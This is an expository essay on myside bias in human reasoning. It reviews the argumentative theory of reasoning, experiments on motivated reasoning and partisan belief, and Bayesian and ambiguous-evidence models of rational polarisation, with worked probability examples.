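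Listeners are in a different position, because accepting a bad argument can harm them and rejecting a good one can deprive them of useful information. They should therefore be demanding, but still accept good arguments. In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber illustrate how such listeners can make a biased speaker useful. Two engineers, Ella and Dick, must agree on a bridge design. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever bridge. If each researched the advantages and disadvantages of both designs, they would duplicate each other's work. If Ella instead collects only the arguments for her design and against his, and Dick does the opposite, they can find the same arguments with half the effort. This works only if both want a good bridge and each will give way to a better argument.

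### The selective laziness experiments

The claim that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own is hard to test, because other people's arguments may simply be worse. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) solved this problem by having people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs. Mercier was a co-author, as were Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who had run the choice blindness experiments with photographs.

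In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five logic problems, each with one premise left unstated. One had the same logical form as asking what follows about a shop's fruit if none of its apples are organic. The valid answer is that some of the fruit is not organic, and a tempting wrong answer is that none of it is organic. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice.

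Immediately afterwards they saw all five problems again. Each time, the researchers reminded them of their own answer, showed them a different answer with an argument supposedly from another participant, and let them change their minds. On four problems the reminder was truthful, and the researchers had written the argument. On the remaining problem, the researchers switched the two answers. Someone who had answered wrongly now read that they had given the valid answer, and someone who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one. The answer and argument attributed to the other participant were really their own.

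At the end, Trouche and colleagues described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Of these, 53% said they had, although only about a third of that group could say which problem it was. Among those who had not noticed, 56% had rejected their own argument and kept the answer falsely presented as theirs.

People may have done better at judging arguments only because they were seeing the problems for a second time. To deal with this, a second experiment added an earlier stage in which 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problem again, gave an argument for their answer and could change it, before going through the same judging stage as in the first experiment. When they produced their arguments, 141 of 164 people kept their quick answer, and people with wrong answers were hardly more likely to change them (17%) than people with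 right ones (13%). But 58% of those who did not notice the switch later rejected their own argument when they thought it was someone else's.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 237 | 174 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among those who had not noticed | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
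| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

The last two rows matter most for the theory because they suggest that people were discriminating rather than just hostile to another person's view. Trouche and colleagues also report that the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The switch gave the correct answer to everyone who had been wrong, so the share would have risen to about 59% even if everyone had kept the answer the screen attributed to them.

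Even the discrimination was modest, since about four in ten of those who had been right rejected their own valid argument. The analysis also left out slightly more than half of the participants in each experiment, and those who noticed the switch were more likely to have solved the problem. Discover Magazine's sceptical *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they kept the answer on the screen, but it does not easily explain why they did so more often when it was correct.

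The experiments also do not separate whose argument it was from whether people agreed with its conclusion. Participants who read "another person's" argument also believed that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people are lazy about any argument whose conclusion they already accept, including other people's. The experiments therefore show that people examine an argument more carefully when they think they disagree with it. Lord and colleagues suspected the same of their students.

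### Whether listeners judge fairly

The theory faces a harder test on questions where people have firm opinions than on logic problems, which few people care much about. Students' ratings in the capital punishment experiment look like biased judgement of other people's evidence. Mercier and Sperber reply that the students were using the task to produce arguments for opinions they already held, rather than really evaluating the studies. They cite evidence that people take longer to read an argument against their own view and spend most of the extra time looking for counterarguments.

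This reply makes the theory harder to refute. If researchers classify every biased evaluation as producing arguments, no experiment on evaluation can count against the theory. The reply also narrows the claim considerably, because people can then judge arguments fairly only when they have no position to defend, and they usually have one on the questions where fair judgement matters most.

Mercier and Sperber say what findings would count against their theory. In *Replies to Critics*, they write that it would be in trouble if people turned out to be deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views. They admit that the opposite claim, that people can judge such reasons objectively, "is not consensual (to say the least)". Their theory would also be weaker if myside bias affected all kinds of thinking, not just reasoning.

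Much of their evidence for good judgement comes from research on persuasion. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students heard strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. The strong arguments had a much greater advantage over the weak ones among students who would have to take the exam themselves, which suggests that people judge arguments carefully when the outcome matters to them. In a commentary published with the 2011 article, the psychologist James Uleman and colleagues call this reasoning circular. Researchers in this tradition classify arguments as strong or weak by first testing how people respond to them, so the experiments cannot show that people recognise good arguments by any independent standard. This objection does not apply to the logic problems, which have provably correct answers.

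People do not always recognise a correct argument when they see one. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi used an old puzzle in which a man buys a horse, sells it at a profit, buys it back for more than he sold it for, and sells it at a profit again. His total profit is the sum of the two profits, but many people subtract the extra money he paid to get the horse back. Those who made this mistake did not change their minds when they saw the correct calculation, but only when the explanation addressed the source of their error. Mercier and Sperber answer that the experiment involved no group discussion, and that people's own reasoning already contained the correct calculation, followed by a wrong step. The experiment still shows that a listener can reject a sound argument without trying to win.

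Mercier and Sperber expect people to put less effort into understanding someone they do not respect, but to reach the same verdict on an argument for a given amount of effort, since a mathematical proof is equally good if a scoundrel wrote it. When Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, the source did not seem to affect how people rated them, though Mercier and Sperber describe these results as preliminary. They add that people may publicly reject an argument that privately troubles them, as a party member might when someone criticises the party's platform.

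### Why persuading others should pay

Even if people produce arguments in a biased way and judge them more fairly, this does not show that reasoning evolved for argument. Dogramaci accepts that myside bias is real and that reasoning probably has some social function, but thinks that Mercier and Sperber have left out a step. Speakers would benefit from making others believe whatever suited them, but myside bias only helps them make others believe what they already believe themselves, and no one has shown why that would be an advantage. If a man persuades his neighbours of his belief that the best mushrooms grow on a certain hill, they may gather plenty for everyone or leave him with none.

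Dogramaci divides the cases by who has better evidence. If the speaker and listener disagree despite having the same evidence, the speaker is as likely to be wrong as the listener, so winning the argument has no general benefit. If the speaker has more evidence and knows it, they can share it, which does not require bias. If the speaker does not know who has better evidence, always pushing their own view will spread the worse-supported view as often as the better-supported one.

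In reply to Dogramaci, Mercier suggested that both sides do best to assume at first that they are right, and then let their listeners judge which beliefs are true. Dogramaci sees no reason to think that this finds the truth more efficiently than moving somewhat towards the views of people who disagree. He also doubts that Ella and Dick are typical, because the considerations for and against a bridge design are unusually hard to find. In most everyday choices they are easier to find, and when people miss them it is often because of myside bias.

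Dogramaci's objection seems weaker where people have to act together. If two hunters can bring down an animal only as a pair, and one believes the herd has gone north, that hunter gains by convincing the other, because each will go where they believe the herd is. Mercier and Sperber connect reasoning with cooperation in small groups. But the need to cooperate explains why people would want to agree, not why one-sided searching would be the best way to reach agreement. The hunters would do even better if each could easily think of reasons why they might be wrong.

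Dogramaci raises a similar doubt about justification. If the reasons people give for their actions are mostly invented, he does not see what others gain by listening to them. He also thinks that explaining reason-giving by its effect on reputation is like saying that people sleep in order to rest. One possible answer is that an invented reason can still commit the person who gives it. Someone who says they missed a meeting because their child was ill has accepted that only something serious excuses an absence, and others can hold them to that next time.

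The cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles (2011), in *Reasoning as a lie detection device*, also asks what speakers gain from arguing, and his answer is status. He points out that natural selection favours traits that benefit the individuals who have them, so Mercier and Sperber can't explain argument just by saying that it improves what a group knows. He thinks people argue to show off. Someone who publicly exposes a lie or an inconsistency gains status, and someone who successfully answers such a charge wins back the status they were about to lose. He notes that few of the academics who commented on Mercier and Sperber's article would have done so anonymously. On this view, better shared knowledge is a side effect of arguing. This would explain why people look for faults in other people's reasoning and support for their own, and why so many arguments concern trivial subjects.

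In reply to a related suggestion, Mercier and Sperber agree that people use arguments to show which group they belong to. But they think this is unlikely to have shaped the ability to reason, because a badge or a plain statement of opinion can do the same thing. That reply works less well against Dessalles, because a badge cannot show that its wearer is good at spotting errors. His proposal is also partly compatible with theirs, since listeners would have little reason to admire someone for exposing a bad argument unless they could tell that it was bad.

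There is little direct evidence for any of these proposals. Mercier and Sperber rely on the match between how people reason and what arguing requires, and they admit that other theories make most of the same predictions. But even if reasoning evolved for something else, they could still be right that people are lazy about their own arguments and strict about other people's.

### Reasoning alone

Several critics think that Mercier and Sperber underrate what people achieve by reasoning for themselves. In another commentary on the 2011 article, the psychologist Darcia Narvaez gives the example of hunters working out why today's hunt failed and what to do differently tomorrow. Jonathan Evans, who worked with Wason on how people justify their answers to the card puzzle, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but thinks people later put it to other uses. He suggests that politicians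 have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 because humans, unlike other animals, can imagine the consequences of something that has never happened. He also points to evidence that people with higher general intelligence are better at solving unfamiliar problems.

Edward Stupple and Linden Ball report that people spend longest on logic problems whose conclusion is believable but does not follow from the premises. If people only looked for support for what they already believed, they should answer these problems quickly, because that support is easy to find. Stupple and Ball think some people resist the believable answer and try to work out the correct one. Those who took longer on these problems also did better overall.

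Mercier and Sperber accept that people can reason well alone. They think that some people, presumably including the 10% or so who solve the card puzzle, learn to distance themselves from their own opinions, which takes practice and goes against a natural tendency. But they dispute that the occasional benefits of solitary reasoning can explain why reasoning evolved and why it has the features it does. Dogramaci replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers must often have been in situations where some unbiased solitary reasoning would have helped them greatly. If so, it is unclear why evolution did not make people better at it.

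The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that a one-sided search could be useful even in private. People benefit from having settled opinions and plans, and someone who keeps changing their mind may never finish anything, so people may collect reasons to protect a decision against their own later doubts. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran suggest another possibility, that private reasoning is a conversation people have learned to hold with themselves, mainly to reach new conclusions. This fits the fact that people change their minds in response to arguments but, as they acknowledge, fits myside bias less well, because someone trying to find the truth has no good reason to look mainly for evidence in favour of their first guess.

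### What the theory does not claim

Mercier and Sperber partly invited the objection that they had reduced reasoning to rhetoric, because they wrote in the abstract of their 2011 article that skilled arguers are "not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that a person who argues brilliantly that there is no threat may still die when the bear attacks, so evolution must have favoured people who were right over those who were persuasive.

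Their answer, in *Argumentation* (2011), is that reasoning is for evaluating arguments as well as for convincing people, so one of its functions is to help people acquire true beliefs. In Sternberg's example, the companion who hears both sides and can tell which has the better case is also a good reasoner. The theory concerns only the ability to produce and judge reasons, so it doesn't imply that people need arguments to notice a bear, which they do by inference.

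The theory also requires that good arguments usually have an advantage over bad ones. If listeners accepted any argument, speakers could exploit them, and if they accepted none, speakers would have no reason to argue. Mercier and Sperber's main evidence that arguments can lead to the truth is that groups often outperform their individual members on problems with a provable answer. On questions without a provable answer, they claim only that good arguments should tend to win, which does not guarantee a true conclusion.

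They think people who argue one-sidedly are mostly unaware of the direction their reasoning takes, though there are exceptions, such as a lawyer who may deliberately search for arguments on one side. They regard myside bias as useful only when someone else supplies the missing objections, and they expect it to do most damage when people reason alone or with others who agree with them.

The theory also applies to people who do not want their position to be true, such as the man who reluctantly blamed his coffee. It is enough that he has taken a position and may have to defend it.

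## The view that people reason toward the conclusions they want

One explanation of myside bias, older than the argumentative theory, is that people reason toward the conclusions they want. For example, people who love coffee find reasons to think it harmless. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) agree with Kunda that a wish affects belief only through reasoning. The wish could change how long people examine the evidence or the method they use to judge it.

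### How a wish could change a belief

The best-known evidence on effort comes from two experiments that the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. The psychologist Dan Gilbert describes them in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In one, people tested themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency by putting saliva on a strip of paper. Some thought the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others thought it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping to see green waited much longer before accepting the result than people hoping not to.

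People may doubt a bad test result for reasons other than wanting a good one. Writing about earlier enzyme tests of this kind, Kunda pointed out that students tend to think themselves healthier than average, so they have grounds to doubt a bad result whether or not they dislike it. Caution, however, would produce the opposite pattern, because giving up on the strip too soon may leave a disease undetected when green means illness, but causes only needless worry when green means health.

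In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of damning information one at a time, stopping when they were sure. People who liked the student turned over more cards than those who disliked the student, who stopped after a few. Most bodies of evidence contain some support for each side, so when a person stops looking can decide the conclusion, even if they judge every item fairly.

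People can also reach a welcome answer by choosing a convenient method. In a 1987 experiment that Kunda describes, people read about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness said the taxi was green. They also learned how reliable the witness was and how likely a taxi was to be green in the first place. If 15 taxis in 100 are green and the witness names colours correctly 80% of the time, the witness would call 12 of the 15 green taxis green, but also 17 of the 85 others. Only 12 of the 29 taxis called green, about 41%, would really be green.

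Most people ignore how common green taxis are and rely on the witness. People asked to answer as the green company's lawyer did consider how common they were, and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the taxi was green when green taxis were rare. Kunda notes that they may have just thought harder, since the experiment did not show whether they would also have considered how common green taxis were when it hurt their client. They were also playing a part, so they may not have believed their own answers.

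People can adjust the standard of judgement too. Most rate themselves above average on vague traits such as sensitivity, partly because they define the trait by what they do well. Fewer do so when experimenters supply a definition. In another of Kunda's studies, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article saying that it seriously endangered women's health. There was no such difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, or among women when the article described the risk as minor. In a follow-up, readers threatened by a study on caffeine rated its methods as less sound than other readers did.

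### What people want

People may want to think well of themselves. Kunda and colleagues led some students to think that introversion helps people succeed and others to think that extraversion does. Students in the first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. They were searching their own past selectively, which experiments on freshly read material could not show.

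*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes a study in which people answered four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later they saw the same questions with the answers, along with two new ones, and could earn money by recalling how they had done. Misremembering a wrong answer as right was six times as likely as the reverse. For the new questions, 56% "remembered" answering correctly and 9% incorrectly. Vanity may explain this, but questions also look easier once people have seen the answers, so they may have inferred that they had answered correctly.

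Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that in political conflicts people mostly want to protect their standing in a group. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, he notes that economic interests don't seem to explain who believes what about climate change or the HPV vaccine. In his account of identity-protective cognition, some factual claims come to signal membership in a group, and members then interpret expert reports, statistics and even what they see for themselves in ways that fit the group's position.

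Some of the evidence comes from a 2011 study by Kahan and colleagues, which Carter and McKenna summarise in *Skepticism Motivated* (2020). In that study, 78% of Americans on the political left thought most scientists agreed that global temperatures were rising, compared with 19% on the right. But 37% on the right and only 20% on the left thought most scientists agreed that nuclear waste could safely be stored underground. The US National Academy of Sciences had reported a consensus on both, so each side tended to miss the agreement that did not suit it. Participants also judged whether a fictional scientist was an expert partly by whether they liked the scientist's conclusion.

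Hutmacher and colleagues draw a related distinction between surface attitudes, such as an opinion about a climate policy, and the worldviews and identities beneath them. This distinction helps explain why the same people resist findings on subjects as different as guns, climate and capital punishment. But many people disagree with their group, and a topic that divides Americans may hardly divide people elsewhere.

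The economists Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs as goods that people value. A belief can be pleasant, or it can help someone resist temptation. For example, a student who is sure that work pays off finds it easier to study. In their model, a person receives good or bad news and either accepts it or finds a way to discount it. The person then lives with the resulting belief, acts on it, and bears the consequences when the truth later comes out.

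Suppose a shopkeeper sees signs that her shop has an even chance of failing next year. If she accepts them, she will spend the year worrying, which she would pay £3,000 to avoid. If she explains them away, she will have a pleasant year but buy too much stock, which will cost her £10,000 if the shop fails. The extra stock would therefore cost her £5,000 on average, so she is better off accepting the signs. If she would lose only £4,000 in a failure, the average cost falls to £2,000 and she is better off deceiving herself. Bénabou and Tirole think people usually make this trade-off without being aware of it.

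To explain how people could fool themselves, they treat a person at different times almost as different people. The shopkeeper who notices the signs in January can neglect, misread or forget them, so when she orders stock in June she has only what is left of them to go on. If she knows she has this habit, she will trust good news less. In a simple version of the model, that doubt cancels out all the comfort she gained, leaving only the harm from her mistakes.

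Some behaviour fits the model well. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. Investors check their portfolios much more often on days when the market has risen. People who avoid bad news can keep a hopeful belief, but that belief is not necessarily false. The self-control motive can also favour unflattering beliefs. A successful student may think of past exams as easy, and take less credit for passing, to work harder for the next one.

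### Why politics is a likely place for it

Unlike the shopkeeper, who eventually suffers for her mistake, a voter who is wrong about the minimum wage almost never does. One vote is extremely unlikely to decide an election, so their false belief makes almost no difference to the policy they live under. Voters also get little feedback, because the effects of a policy are distant and hard to trace. But someone who openly disagrees with friends or fellow churchgoers on a question that marks group membership may lose friends.

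Kahan therefore objects to experiments that pay people for correct answers to political questions. He argues, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, that the money gives people a reason to be accurate that they do not have as citizens. His objection makes his view harder to test, because people who change an answer for a small payment may never have sincerely believed it.

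Social pressure also explains what people say better than what they believe, because a voter could privately disagree and keep quiet. Bénabou and Tirole mention that people might also believe what they say because those who have convinced themselves are better at convincing others.

### Williams's defence

The philosopher Daniel Williams builds on this idea in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023), though he concedes that most of the usual evidence is ambiguous. In one experiment, liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, and their judgments depended on whether they thought the protest was against abortion or for gay rights. They may have wanted their opponents to look bad, or they may have already believed that their opponents behave badly and interpreted what they saw accordingly. Williams thinks experiments can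 rarely rule out every explanation based on prior beliefs, and that researchers should also compare how much each theory explains.

According to Williams's theory, people who identify with a party treat it as an alliance and its success as their own. They therefore want to argue for it and, somewhat like press secretaries, search for whatever makes it look good. They mostly do this without noticing. The theory mainly concerns politically engaged people, since many others have no settled opinions on most policies.

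The theory can explain why partisans believe things that distress them, which a desire for comfort cannot. They exaggerate the dangers their party promises to deal with, including the other party. The theory also explains why partisans can accept the same fact and still disagree about what it means. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans in one study came to agree on how many American casualties there were and that no weapons of mass destruction had turned up. But they disagreed about whether the number of casualties was high and why nobody had found the weapons.

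A critic could reply that partisans pick up these interpretations from their own side's politicians and news outlets because they trust them. Williams answers that people favour their group even when nobody has told them what to think, and that people seeking accuracy would have no reason to trust such obviously biased sources. The second answer seems weaker, because a news source's bias is much more obvious to people who disagree with it.

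Williams also admits that some partisans avoid hearing the other side, which is odd for an advocate. The debaters in the 1964 experiment, by contrast, chose to read their opponents' material. Williams suggests that partisans may be showing loyalty, or may prefer to get ready-made rebuttals from their own side.

The theory also explains opposite results a little too easily. Partisans who reject a fact can be described as defending their party, and those who accept it as trying to be credible advocates. The theory would be hard to defend if partisans regularly accepted damaging facts and then thought less of their party, without finding an excuse.

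### What limits the effect of a wish

People who hold this view agree that wishes influence conclusions only within limits. In another experiment that Kunda describes, students watched a man get a perfect score in a sample of a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner. They also thought that luck mattered more and that the average student was better at the quiz, which made his score less impressive. But even his future opponents rated him above average, because they had just seen him answer everything correctly. Wishes also seem to have little effect when people know almost nothing about someone, since they have nothing they can use to justify the conclusion they want.

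People should be less prone to wishful thinking when a mistake would have serious consequences. But Kunda suspected that high stakes might sometimes make the bias worse, because people who would lose a lot by being wrong may work harder to justify what they hope is true. In 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to test this. Her caffeine study shows why the effect of high stakes is hard to predict, since a more serious health risk makes a mistake more harmful and the news more unwelcome.

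At some point, evidence must also overcome the wish to believe otherwise. Bénabou and Tirole expect that people can deny the truth only until it becomes undeniable. Williams cites research in which supporters of all parties acknowledged an economic crisis once it was bad enough, then disagreed about whom to blame. None of these theories includes a threshold for how much evidence is enough, so they predict the direction of the bias better than its size.

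### Whether people should be less sure of their political beliefs

If wishes shape political reasoning, people who reach false conclusions that way are clearly not justified in believing them. The philosophers Carter and McKenna argue that people who reach true conclusions that way may not be justified either. They imagine a student, Tim, who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. His family respects climate science, so he correctly believes that human activity is warming the planet, and he has good evidence for it. If he had grown up in a family that scorned climate science, he would have rejected the same claim just as readily.

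In their other example, Rae irrationally trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses three pieces of evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence from a Frenchman. Her belief now rests on good evidence, but she accepts that evidence only because of the mapmaker's nationality. Carter and McKenna say that neither she nor Tim is justified, because each accepts good reasons on some basis other than their quality.

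Carter and McKenna then consider Diane, who accepts climate science because the evidence seems good to her, and does not care who approves. After reading the research on motivated reasoning, she realises that people are poor judges of why they believe things, and that she would feel the same way if her politics had led her to the belief. She cannot rule out that they did. On some theories of knowledge, that doubt undermines her belief, even though she reasoned well. Carter and McKenna do not insist on this conclusion, and they grant that real people's reasons are more complicated than Tim's.

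Tim might reply that relying on people one trusts is sensible, since nobody can check climate science alone. Carter and McKenna answer that it depends on the reason for the trust. Sharing someone's values does not make that person right about temperatures, and trusting people who share their values led many American liberals to the scientific consensus on climate but led many of them away from it on nuclear waste. This is a good reply to someone who relies on shared values alone, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that people with the same values are less likely to deceive them, which is at least relevant to whether those people are telling the truth.

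The argument also does not justify doubting every belief equally. Diane can compare her opinion with what the National Academy of Sciences reports, including on questions where the answer does not suit her side, and a belief that survives this deserves more confidence than one she has only heard from friends. People also cannot fairly use the argument only against their opponents, since Ditto and colleagues found roughly equal bias on the two sides of American politics.

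Doubt can also have political drawbacks. McKenna and Ranalli (2025), in *Skepticism and Political Conservatism*, discuss the philosopher Jonathan Ichikawa's argument that scepticism makes people reluctant to believe what the evidence supports and to act on it. Someone who stops supporting any climate policy because their reasoning might be biased has made a choice that also has consequences. But being less sure doesn't have to stop people from acting. They often act sensibly on beliefs they hold with only moderate confidence, as when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

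The weakest part of Carter and McKenna's argument is its factual premise that people commonly accept evidence because it suits their group. The survey figures on climate and nuclear waste do not establish this. Two people who began with different beliefs, or who had good reason to trust different sources, could give the same answers as the people surveyed while both trying to get the facts right.

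## The view that the pattern is sensible updating from different beliefs

Two people who start from different beliefs can read the same study, rate it differently, and both be reasoning well. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how. It gives the probability that a person should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence. The answer depends on the person's prior belief and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. For a claim H and evidence E, the rule is:

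P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior belief in the claim, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it at all. P(H | E) is what the person should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and is P(E | H) divided by the chance of the same evidence if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

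### Rating a study by its result

Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that homework improves exam results, and has no preference either way. She thinks any new study has a 70% chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time.

She then reads a study that found homework does not help. If homework does help, the chance of that result is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. If it does not help, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Given her prior belief, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.332. Her belief that homework helps should fall to 0.8 × 0.22 ÷ 0.332, or about 0.53.

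She should also trust the study less. Given what she believes about homework, a sound study had only a 0.26 chance of producing this result, compared with 0.5 for an unsound one. Her probability that the study is sound should therefore fall from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.26 ÷ 0.332, or about 0.55. If the study had found that homework helps, her probability that it was sound should have risen to about 0.78, and her probability that homework helps to about 0.93.

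The table adds a neighbour who makes the same assumptions about studies but thinks it only 0.2 probable that homework helps.

| | At the start | After a study against homework | After a study in favour | After one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's belief that homework helps | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Neighbour's belief that homework helps | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Woman's rating of the study as sound | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.42 (against), 0.71 (in favour) |
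| Neighbour's rating of the study as sound | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.71 (against), 0.42 (in favour) |

Two people with different beliefs can each be harsher on the study that contradicts their own view, and neither is making a mistake. People reason the same way when they doubt a thermometer that shows 40 degrees on a snowy day. Lord and colleagues accepted this about their own experiment on capital punishment, and noted that it is reasonable to be sceptical about reports of herbal cures for cancer.

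Mixed evidence does not polarise the two neighbours in this model. One study of each kind leaves both where they started, and any single study moves them in the same direction. Different prior beliefs can therefore explain why Lord's students rated the two studies so differently, but this simple model cannot explain why they reported that their views had moved further apart. This is a minor problem for the model, because later experiments that measured attitudes before and after mostly found no such movement.

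### How mixed evidence could push people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out which richer models can produce polarisation. They considered two people who agree about how the relevant facts are connected and differ only in their prior beliefs. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, the two must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about. For example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

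One of their models of the capital punishment experiment adds a belief about experts. When most experts are right about deterrence, a study reports the truth nine times in ten. When most experts are wrong, their bias distorts research, and studies come out either way equally often. Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 but thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that most experts believe in it. Bob's two probabilities are the reverse. Two studies conflict half of the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18% of the time if they are right. Alice therefore takes conflicting studies as evidence that the experts are wrong, which to her makes deterrence more likely. Her belief rises from 0.8 to about 0.88, while Bob's falls from 0.2 to about 0.12.

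This model fits Lord's students badly, because they thought that the research supported their own side. If Alice thought there was a 0.8 probability that most experts agreed with her, the same two studies should lower her belief to about 0.69. People who believe that the research supports their side usually believe that the experts do too, though the two beliefs are not quite the same. The model also predicts that the study against deterrence should make supporters less confident, whether they read it first or second. But supporters who read it second reported becoming slightly more confident.

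Jern and colleagues have another model that does not depend on beliefs about experts, and they tested its logic with an invented medical problem. A patient has one of four diseases, L1 and L2 in one class and Y1 and Y2 in another, and the treatment depends only on the class. A test identifies the right disease 70% of the time and gives each of the others 10% of the time. One doctor thinks Y1 is the most likely disease (40%) and L1 very unlikely (5%), and puts the probability of the Y class at 65%. Two test results come back, one for L1 and one for Y1. At least one must be wrong, and the doctor has good reason to think it is the L1 result, so the doctor's confidence in the Y class should rise to about 82%. A second doctor, who starts with the L and Y probabilities swapped, should become equally confident in the L class.

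In the experiment, 417 people recruited online saw a chart of how common each disease was, judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, and judged again after seeing two conflicting tests. The researchers chose the tests so that some people should become more certain, some should become less certain, and some should not change. When the researchers also pointed out that the two tests could not both be right and asked which was more likely to be right, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% of those who should not have changed. Of those who should have become less certain, 63% did so, compared with 39% of those who should not have changed.

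These people had no stake in an invented disease, so conflicting evidence can strengthen a belief in people who have no wish for it to be true. But many of them did not follow the model. When they were not asked the extra question, those who should have become more certain most often became less certain. Jern and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out such explanations of the older experiments. That is fair, though a model with adjustable assumptions can fit many results after the fact.

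### Polarisation that people can see coming

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks models like these leave out the most troubling part of polarisation. In the homework example, the woman expects a study in favour with probability 0.668, which would raise her confidence to 0.934, and a study against with probability 0.332, which would lower it to 0.53. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8, which is her current confidence. The two always match on the standard Bayesian account, because anyone who expects the evidence to make them more confident should be more confident already.

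Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that people can often predict how their beliefs will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no opinion on whether some statements are true purely by virtue of their meaning, but he knew that most students at Oxford accepted the idea and most at Harvard rejected it. He could therefore predict his future opinion from his choice of university, although the choice was not evidence about the question. Similarly, someone about to take up politics can expect to end up with a party's whole set of opinions. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that most rational explanations of polarisation fail to account for this predictability.

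His own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that makes it reasonable to be unsure what one ought to conclude. For example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether it can, with heads meaning that there is a word. If she finds a word, she knows the answer. If she doesn't, she may be missing something obvious, as when someone gives up on "_E_RT" and then feels foolish on hearing "heart".

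In Dorst's model, Haley finds the word half of the time when there is one. On the standard account, she should lower her belief that there is a word from 1/2 to 1/3 whenever she finds nothing, and her average belief remains 1/2. Dorst suggests that strings with a word in them look subtly more like words, and that she should respond to this even though she cannot be sure she has noticed it. If she misses a real word, her belief should rise to 2/3, and if there is no word, it should fall to 1/3. Her belief always moves toward the truth, but on average it moves further when there is a word. Her average belief after the search is about 0.58, so she can expect to become more confident that there is a word.

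Dorst tested whether real people behave this way. Some participants saw a word puzzle that had a solution only if a coin had landed heads, and others saw one that had a solution only if it had landed tails. On average, the first group ended up 57.7% confident of heads and the second 36.3%. The groups moved apart less when the evidence was a marble drawn from one of two urns with known contents. Such evidence is sometimes weak but never ambiguous in Dorst's sense.

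This shows that the two groups polarised, and that Dorst could predict it, but not that they were right to polarise. Participants could work out exactly what a red marble meant, but had to guess how often they would overlook a word. If they overestimated this, they would have lowered their confidence too little after a failed search, and an ordinary error would have pushed the groups apart.

Dorst applies the same reasoning to how people examine studies. Finding a flaw in a study, like finding a word, makes it clear what to conclude. Someone who finds no flaw is left unsure whether the study is good or the flaw is well hidden. People are better at finding flaws in studies that go against their beliefs, since learning to believe something includes learning to answer objections to it. Someone who wants an accurate opinion therefore has reason to use their limited time on the study they disagree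 with. In Dorst's simulations, the opinions of two groups who always chose what to examine in this way, purely for accuracy, diverged.

He accepts that this is partly tragic. People choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate if they examined both sides equally, yet at each step it seems better to examine the study that challenges their view. To explain shifts that people can predict with confidence, rather than just small expected ones, he also has to relax his standard of rationality. His ideal reasoner forgets the details of each puzzle and needs to expect improvement only on the questions that matter to them.

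*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard account. Haley either notices something word-like about the string or does not, and either outcome counts as her observation. If she had decided in advance how likely each observation was if there was a word and if there was not, no ambiguity would remain and she could not expect her belief to rise. The reply accepts that real people cannot track so many probabilities, so their beliefs may drift predictably, but it counts the drift as a failure of rationality.

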